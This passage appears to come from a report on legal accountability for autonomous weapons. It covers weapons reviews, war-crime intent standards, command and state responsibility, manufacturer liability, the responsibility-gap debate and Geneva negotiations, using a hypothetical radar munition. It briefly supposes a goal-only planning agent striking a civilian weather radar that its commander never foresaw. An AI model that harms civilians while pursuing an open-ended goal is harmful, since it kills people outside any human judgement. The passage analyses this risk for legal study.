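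Each government also conducts its own reviews, so one might accept the radar munitions at 14% and another reject them, and neither would know about the other's decision. The lawyers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and no outside body checks their conclusions. A foreign buyer's review provides a second opinion, but only if the weapon is for export and the buyer has competent reviewers.

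Governments can share their review methods without revealing secrets about particular weapons. Britain and Australia have published accounts of theirs, and France has proposed that states exchange information and define best practices together. Britain told the Geneva group that the main value of its paragraph on reviews was in encouraging such exchanges. Exchanges could help a government that wants to conduct good reviews but does not know how, though they would not show outsiders whether a government follows its own procedure.

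A ministry could safely publish a little more, including how many systems its lawyers had reviewed and how many they had rejected or restricted. If they had approved 50 AI-enabled weapons in a row without conditions, outsiders would have good reason to question how thorough the reviews were. The ministry should not reveal the classifier's error rates or the signals it recognises, because an enemy could use them to fool the munitions.

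## Who answers when a person set only the objective

Even a good legal review cannot prevent every mistake. Suppose lawyers approve the six radar munitions, and a commander releases them with the objective "destroy air-defence radars". One munition picks up a civilian weather radar whose pulses resemble an enemy radar's, dives at it and kills the three people working there. Prosecutors might charge the commander or a superior, the victims' government might bring a claim against the commander's state, and the families might sue the manufacturer.

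For most of these routes, it matters what the commander knew before launch. Consider three commanders:

- The careful commander had fresh intelligence of four enemy radars and 40 civilian transmitters, all unattended. The weather station's staff moved in only that morning.
- The incurious commander never asked what else was transmitting in the area.
- The informed commander knew that there were 200 civilian transmitters and that the classifier wrongly accepts 2.9% of them, and launched anyway.

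### War crimes and the commander's knowledge

Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, lists war crimes. They include intentionally directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under Article 30, the court can normally convict only a person who acted with intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted those words to require virtual certainty.

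A lawful objective, such as destroying air-defence radars, helps the defence because it is evidence that the commander meant to attack military targets. A commander who took care over the weapon's risks has committed no war crime, and one who never asked about them probably hasn't either, since liability under Article 30 of the Rome Statute depends on what a person knew and intended, not on what they should have known.

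The informed commander's case is closer. If the classifier's errors are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that it will accept at least one of the 200 civilian transmitters as a target. But most of these are unattended masts. If ten have staff, the chance that it will accept one of those is only about one in four, and the chance of a strike is lower because the munitions may run out first. The commander was virtually certain that the classifier would mistake some civilian object for a target, but far from certain that anyone would die. A prosecutor might therefore prove a crime against property but not one against the three victims. Even on the property charge, the defence could argue that the commander directed the attack at radars and merely expected some errors.

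Judges can infer intent from the choice of weapon. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb. At that range the rockets scattered too widely to hit a specific target in the city, and the judges treated this as evidence that the attack was aimed at civilians. Judges could draw the same inference about a commander who released the radar munitions over a city with one enemy radar and thousands of civilian transmitters.

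Without such evidence, prosecutions are rare. After the 2015 US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges. It explained that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital and that "war crime" usually refers to intentional acts.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Additional Protocol I instead uses the word "wilfully". It makes attacking civilians a grave breach, which states must prosecute, if the attacker acts wilfully and causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol interprets the word to include recklessness, meaning that the attacker is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, and to exclude ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this reading in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić for the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo.

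On that standard, the informed commander accepted a substantial risk to the staff and could be guilty of more than a property crime. The incurious commander is harder to judge. Someone who avoids asking because the answer might stop the attack has arguably accepted the risk to whatever is there, while someone who forgets to ask has been negligent.

Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, examined this problem in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the war crime of attacking civilians. Users of these weapons will seldom want to kill civilians but may knowingly risk doing so. Many cases will therefore depend on whether the crime covers recklessness or *dolus eventualis*, a related civil-law concept in which a person foresees a harm and accepts it.

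Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", so a prosecutor could argue that "intentionally" in Article 8 keeps the broader meaning that "wilfully" has in the protocol. The court has generally not been receptive to such standards, and in 2009 its judges held in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, that Article 30 excludes *dolus eventualis*. National courts can apply their own laws, and many countries' military codes punish careless killing or neglect of duty without calling it a war crime.

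A recklessness standard must also be limited to unjustified risks, because almost every bombardment near a town involves some risk to civilians, and the law often permits it. A legal review can help show that a risk was unjustified. If the lawyers forbade launches in areas with more than 42 civilian transmitters, a commander who knew that limit and launched in an area with 200 would find it hard to call the risk reasonable.

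### Why a munition is not a subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control. A commander is liable if they knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them punished. "Should have known" is a much easier standard for prosecutors to meet than the one in Article 30.

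This rule requires someone else to have committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge. A commander also cannot have a munition punished. The rule therefore does not make a commander liable for a munition as if it were a badly supervised soldier. Human Rights Watch made similar points in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, adding that a commander may be unable to predict an unlawful strike in time to prevent it.

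Article 28 still applies to the people who use the weapon. Suppose a colonel should realise that launch officers are repeatedly releasing munitions that are virtually certain to hit occupied civilian buildings. If those launches are war crimes and the colonel does nothing, the colonel can be guilty too. But if the officers lacked the necessary intent, the colonel is not liable under Article 28, however careless the supervision. The standard for superiors is easier to meet than the one for their subordinates, but it applies only when the subordinates have committed a crime.

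In Just Security, Tan writes that if the drones attack the scattered tanks unlawfully, it is unclear whether or how command responsibility could apply to the commander who approved the original target. If the commander personally ordered the launch, it may be better to ask what they knew about the risk that the drones would start a new search than to treat the drones as disobedient troops.

### The state's responsibility

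A claim against a state doesn't usually require proof of anyone's intent. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

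State responsibility does not depend on how the weapon is classified. The GGE on LAWS (2022) agreed that every internationally wrongful act involving these weapons entails the state's responsibility. A government whose officer released the munitions therefore cannot avoid a claim by showing that they selected the weather radar themselves.

The claimant must still prove a breach. One precedent is a 2004 decision by the claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Eritrean aircraft had dropped bombs around a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekelle. The commission accepted that Eritrea had meant to attack the airport, but found it liable for not taking all feasible precautions.

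The incurious commander's state could be liable on the same ground, because counting the other transmitters was feasible and nobody did it. The informed commander's state could also be liable on that ground. The careful commander's state has a good defence, since the law allows for reasonable mistakes. If that defence succeeds, nobody will have broken the law, even though three civilians died.

Even a good claim may be hard to enforce. Victims usually depend on their own government to bring it, and the International Court of Justice can hear only disputes both states have agreed to submit. In 2012 the court held that Germany was immune from civil suits in Italy over its forces' wartime crimes. Governments sometimes pay anyway. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, without accepting legal liability.

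### Suing the manufacturer

The families could argue that the classifier was defective because it mistook a weather radar for a military one. The makers would reply that no classifier is perfect and that they disclosed the error rate to the army, which chose where to use the classifier. The families' claim would be stronger if the makers knew the true rate was 2.9% but reported 1%.

American law adds obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter crash, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many design claims. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. A maker that hid the 2.9% rate could lose this protection.

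But another rule could still block the case. Relatives of the Vincennes victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected all their claims, because a law that preserves the government's immunity for combat activities also barred those against the contractors. The families in the radar example might do better in another country's courts, but they would still need technical evidence that the army and the makers may keep secret.

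### The responsibility-gap argument

Philosophers began discussing this problem before these legal questions became urgent. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can answer for a machine only if they can sufficiently predict and control it, and that machines which learn escape this control. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and *Mind the Gap* made a legal case for a ban. Together, their arguments run roughly like this:

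1. If an attack wrongly kills people, there must be someone whom others can fairly hold responsible.
2. People are responsible only for what they could sufficiently foresee and control.
3. Nobody can sufficiently foresee or control the choices of an autonomous weapon.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore some wrongful killings by these weapons would have nobody to answer for them, and armed forces should not use such weapons.

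The fourth premise is the least controversial. Sparrow pointed out that people cannot meaningfully punish a machine that cannot suffer. Stanciuc's report on the November conference, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), takes its headline from a similar remark.

The first premise demands more than existing law does. If the careful commander's attack kills the weather staff, perhaps no individual deserves blame. The same may be true when a soldier reasonably mistakes a civilian for an attacker in the dark. Sparrow could reply that the soldier at least made a decision that others can examine, and that a just war requires someone to take responsibility for every death. But forbidding every weapon that can cause an innocent mistake seems too strict. The premise is more convincing if it covers only harms that people could reasonably have prevented.

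The third premise conflates foresight of a particular strike, which the commander lacks, with foresight of how often the classifier will err, which the commander can have. We usually blame someone who throws stones from a motorway bridge, even though they can't predict which car they will hit. The premise is stronger for Matthias's learning machines, because past tests may no longer describe how they behave. The radar munitions do not learn in flight, so their errors stay within a range engineers can measure, provided the area resembles the test sites.

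Most of the apparent gap in the radar example therefore arises because the developers and the commander each know only part of what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to prevent this division of knowledge, and armed forces can correct it without changing the munitions.

### Accepting, sharing or paying for the risk

Some critics accept that nobody controls each choice an autonomous weapon makes, but argue that someone can still be responsible. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance. Anyone who wanted to deploy the weapon would first have to find a person willing to answer for what it did.

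A person who signs to take the blame for an attack has good reason to ask about error rates and to refuse a dangerous launch. But signing does not amount to the intent that a war crime requires, and courts should not imprison people merely because they agreed to take the blame. The arrangement is also unfair if a junior officer has no real chance to refuse. It is a better basis for resignation, discipline or a public explanation than for criminal punishment.

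Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) argued for sharing responsibility across the chain of command and the developers. This fits the radar example, where the error could arise because an engineer labelled recordings badly, a manager shortened the tests, and the commander ignored the number of transmitters. Each could answer for their own failure. But several small failures can together cause three deaths without any one of them being serious enough to punish, and investigators would need good records to separate them.

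Rebecca Crootof would place more of the burden on states. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and proposed that states pay for those violations even when no individual is at fault. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks with any weapon. Under the broader proposal, the families would receive compensation even in the careful commander's case.

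War torts would also give armies a financial reason to improve their classifiers. However, a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and compensation does not express blame as a conviction does. The proposal therefore works best alongside prosecutions, as Crootof intended. The main obstacle is political, since states would have to agree to pay for harms they can often ignore under existing law.

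### The nearest person takes the blame

People may also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone," the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system instead of a person. One of Elish's cases was the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to handle a confusing emergency. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had shaped both their skills and the situation.

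In the radar example, the person at risk of blame is whoever pressed the launch button. That person may have received the objective from a headquarters and the profile from engineers, with no information about the other transmitters. A definition that requires a human-set objective could make this worse by giving investigators an obvious person to hold responsible. Similarly, if an army's only safeguard is an officer who approves recommendations, automation bias makes an error likely, and the approval makes the officer easy to blame.

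People can also blame the machine, as happened after the Minab school strike. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) is a partisan newsletter article whose headline goes further than its text, which also describes failures of intelligence and staffing. People who assign either kind of blame can overlook those who decided how many analysts to keep and how fast they should work. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to authenticate targets, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

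A public inquiry could distinguish these causes. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report in July, described an independent investigation that began in March and whose investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Its results had not been released. A July commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), criticised the lack of a US rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

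The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, but that finding does not establish any individual's guilt. A criminal court would have to decide who knew what, to a higher standard of proof. Because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court could consider the strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the matter. The United States could veto a referral.

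### What the Geneva text requires

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS covers accountability in five paragraphs, which begin by stating that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the machine, but it does not identify which person should answer for the weather radar.

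Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. They must also prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. To support this, the draft recommends understandable interfaces, guidance and training. The training should cover what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances where people expect to use it.

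Those measures address the problem of divided knowledge. A commander who has learned what a 2.9% error rate means among 200 transmitters can more fairly be held responsible for ignoring it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) supported the measures for a similar reason, arguing that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. According to a United Nations transcript, Panama told the group in September that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. In the same debate, Britain warned against focusing too narrowly on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life.

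In another United Nations transcript, the chair explains that part of the text distinguishes command from control because the personnel who control a weapon may not be those in the broader chain of command. The distinction is useful in the radar example if a headquarters sets the objective and a separate crew launches the munitions. An investigator should then examine both the headquarters and the crew, rather than assume that the crew's superior knew what the crew knew.

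The final negotiations softened some of these duties. Presenting a revised draft on 3 September, the chair said he had changed two late paragraphs to reflect states' differing obligations (United Nations transcript). He had cut one of them, probably the paragraph on investigations, to its essence so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. Türkiye's reservation about legal reviews, that each state is bound only by its own existing obligations, applied to every "must" in the text (United Nations transcript). The adopted report still includes measures on responsibility and accountability, but it leaves armies to investigate their own conduct.

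States disagree about whether existing law is sufficient. In March, the chair told Reuters that some states want new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 stressed the importance of people's role in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability" (United Nations). Neither settles the question of intent. A new treaty could help most by requiring states to criminalize reckless use of these weapons in their own laws.

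Investigators would also need evidence. In a 2022 study for SIPRI, Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin concluded that existing law provides a basis for holding both states and individuals responsible, but that applying it to autonomous weapons raises practical and legal difficulties. They recommended clarifying who is responsible for what and treating traceability, the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to people, as important. Mexico told the group that explainability and traceability help to ensure accountability (United Nations transcript). For the radar munitions, this could mean keeping the intelligence report, the error rates and the order together at headquarters, since the munition will be destroyed.

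### What NSPM-11 requires of commanders

President Trump's June memorandum, which also ordered the revision of the Pentagon's directive, provides that commanders, directors and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command for "these obligations" (White House). The obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, so the provision does not make a commander accountable for a munition that hits a weather radar. The commander remains subject to the law of armed conflict and to military law independently of this provision.

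The memorandum's definition of the chain of command is more relevant. It defines the chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". Software cannot be part of the chain because the chain consists of individuals. But the definition doesn't specify what those individuals must know, and all three commanders in the radar example had the same lawful objective.

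Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the memorandum's accountability language strong but its enforcement mechanisms thin, because the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight or reporting requirement and leaves the burden on commanders and agency heads. The memorandum also states that it creates no enforceable rights against the United States, so the families could not base a claim on it.

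### Describing the targets or stating a goal

A definition built on human-set objectives ensures that investigators can name someone, but whether they can fairly hold that person responsible depends largely on what the objective contained. A commander might set the radar munitions to strike transmitters that match four enemy radar models, within a specified area and for 40 minutes. The commander might instead instruct a planning agent to make sure that friendly aircraft can cross safely.

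| | Description of targets, place and time | Goal only |
|---|---|---|
| What the commander can judge before launch | Whether attacks on such objects, there and then, are likely to be lawful | Whether the result is worth pursuing |
| What investigators can check | The error rate, the other transmitters and what the commander knew of both | Why the commander trusted the agent with so open a task |
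| War crimes charge | Possible if the commander knew or, on a broader standard, accepted what would happen | Harder, because the commander may have foreseen no particular kind of strike |
| Claim against the state | Possible if the attack broke a rule, such as the duty of precaution | Also possible, and the lack of precautions may be easier to prove |

Investigators can compare the strike with the description. If the weather radar was outside the area, the munition malfunctioned or somebody programmed it wrongly. If the radar was inside the area and matched the profile, investigators can ask whether the profile was too broad and why nobody removed that radar model from it. This commander, like the careful one, may still be innocent.

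An agent given only a goal might strike the weather radar because air-defence crews use its forecasts. The commander could truthfully say that they had never considered this possibility. A criminal law that requires intent and knowledge can then favour the commander who specified less, even though that commander took the greater risk. Sharing responsibility with the developers does not help much, because they could say that they built a general planner and did not know what anyone would ask it to do.

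One remedy is to fault the officer for the launch instead of the strike. If armed forces forbid officers to release a weapon without specifying the types of target, the area and the duration, an officer who launches one with only a goal breaks that rule, and investigators don't have to prove that the officer foresaw the attack on the weather radar. The Geneva group's measures for limiting a weapon's effects could serve as such a rule if states made them mandatory in their own military law.

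The person who sets the objective must also have the information and authority to set it well. One delegation argued in September that when the people planning an attack have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement (United Nations transcript). That is a good reason to hold the planners responsible for the choice of target. An officer who only enters a headquarters' description of radars into the munitions has made no such judgement, and the people who wrote and approved the description are mainly responsible for it.
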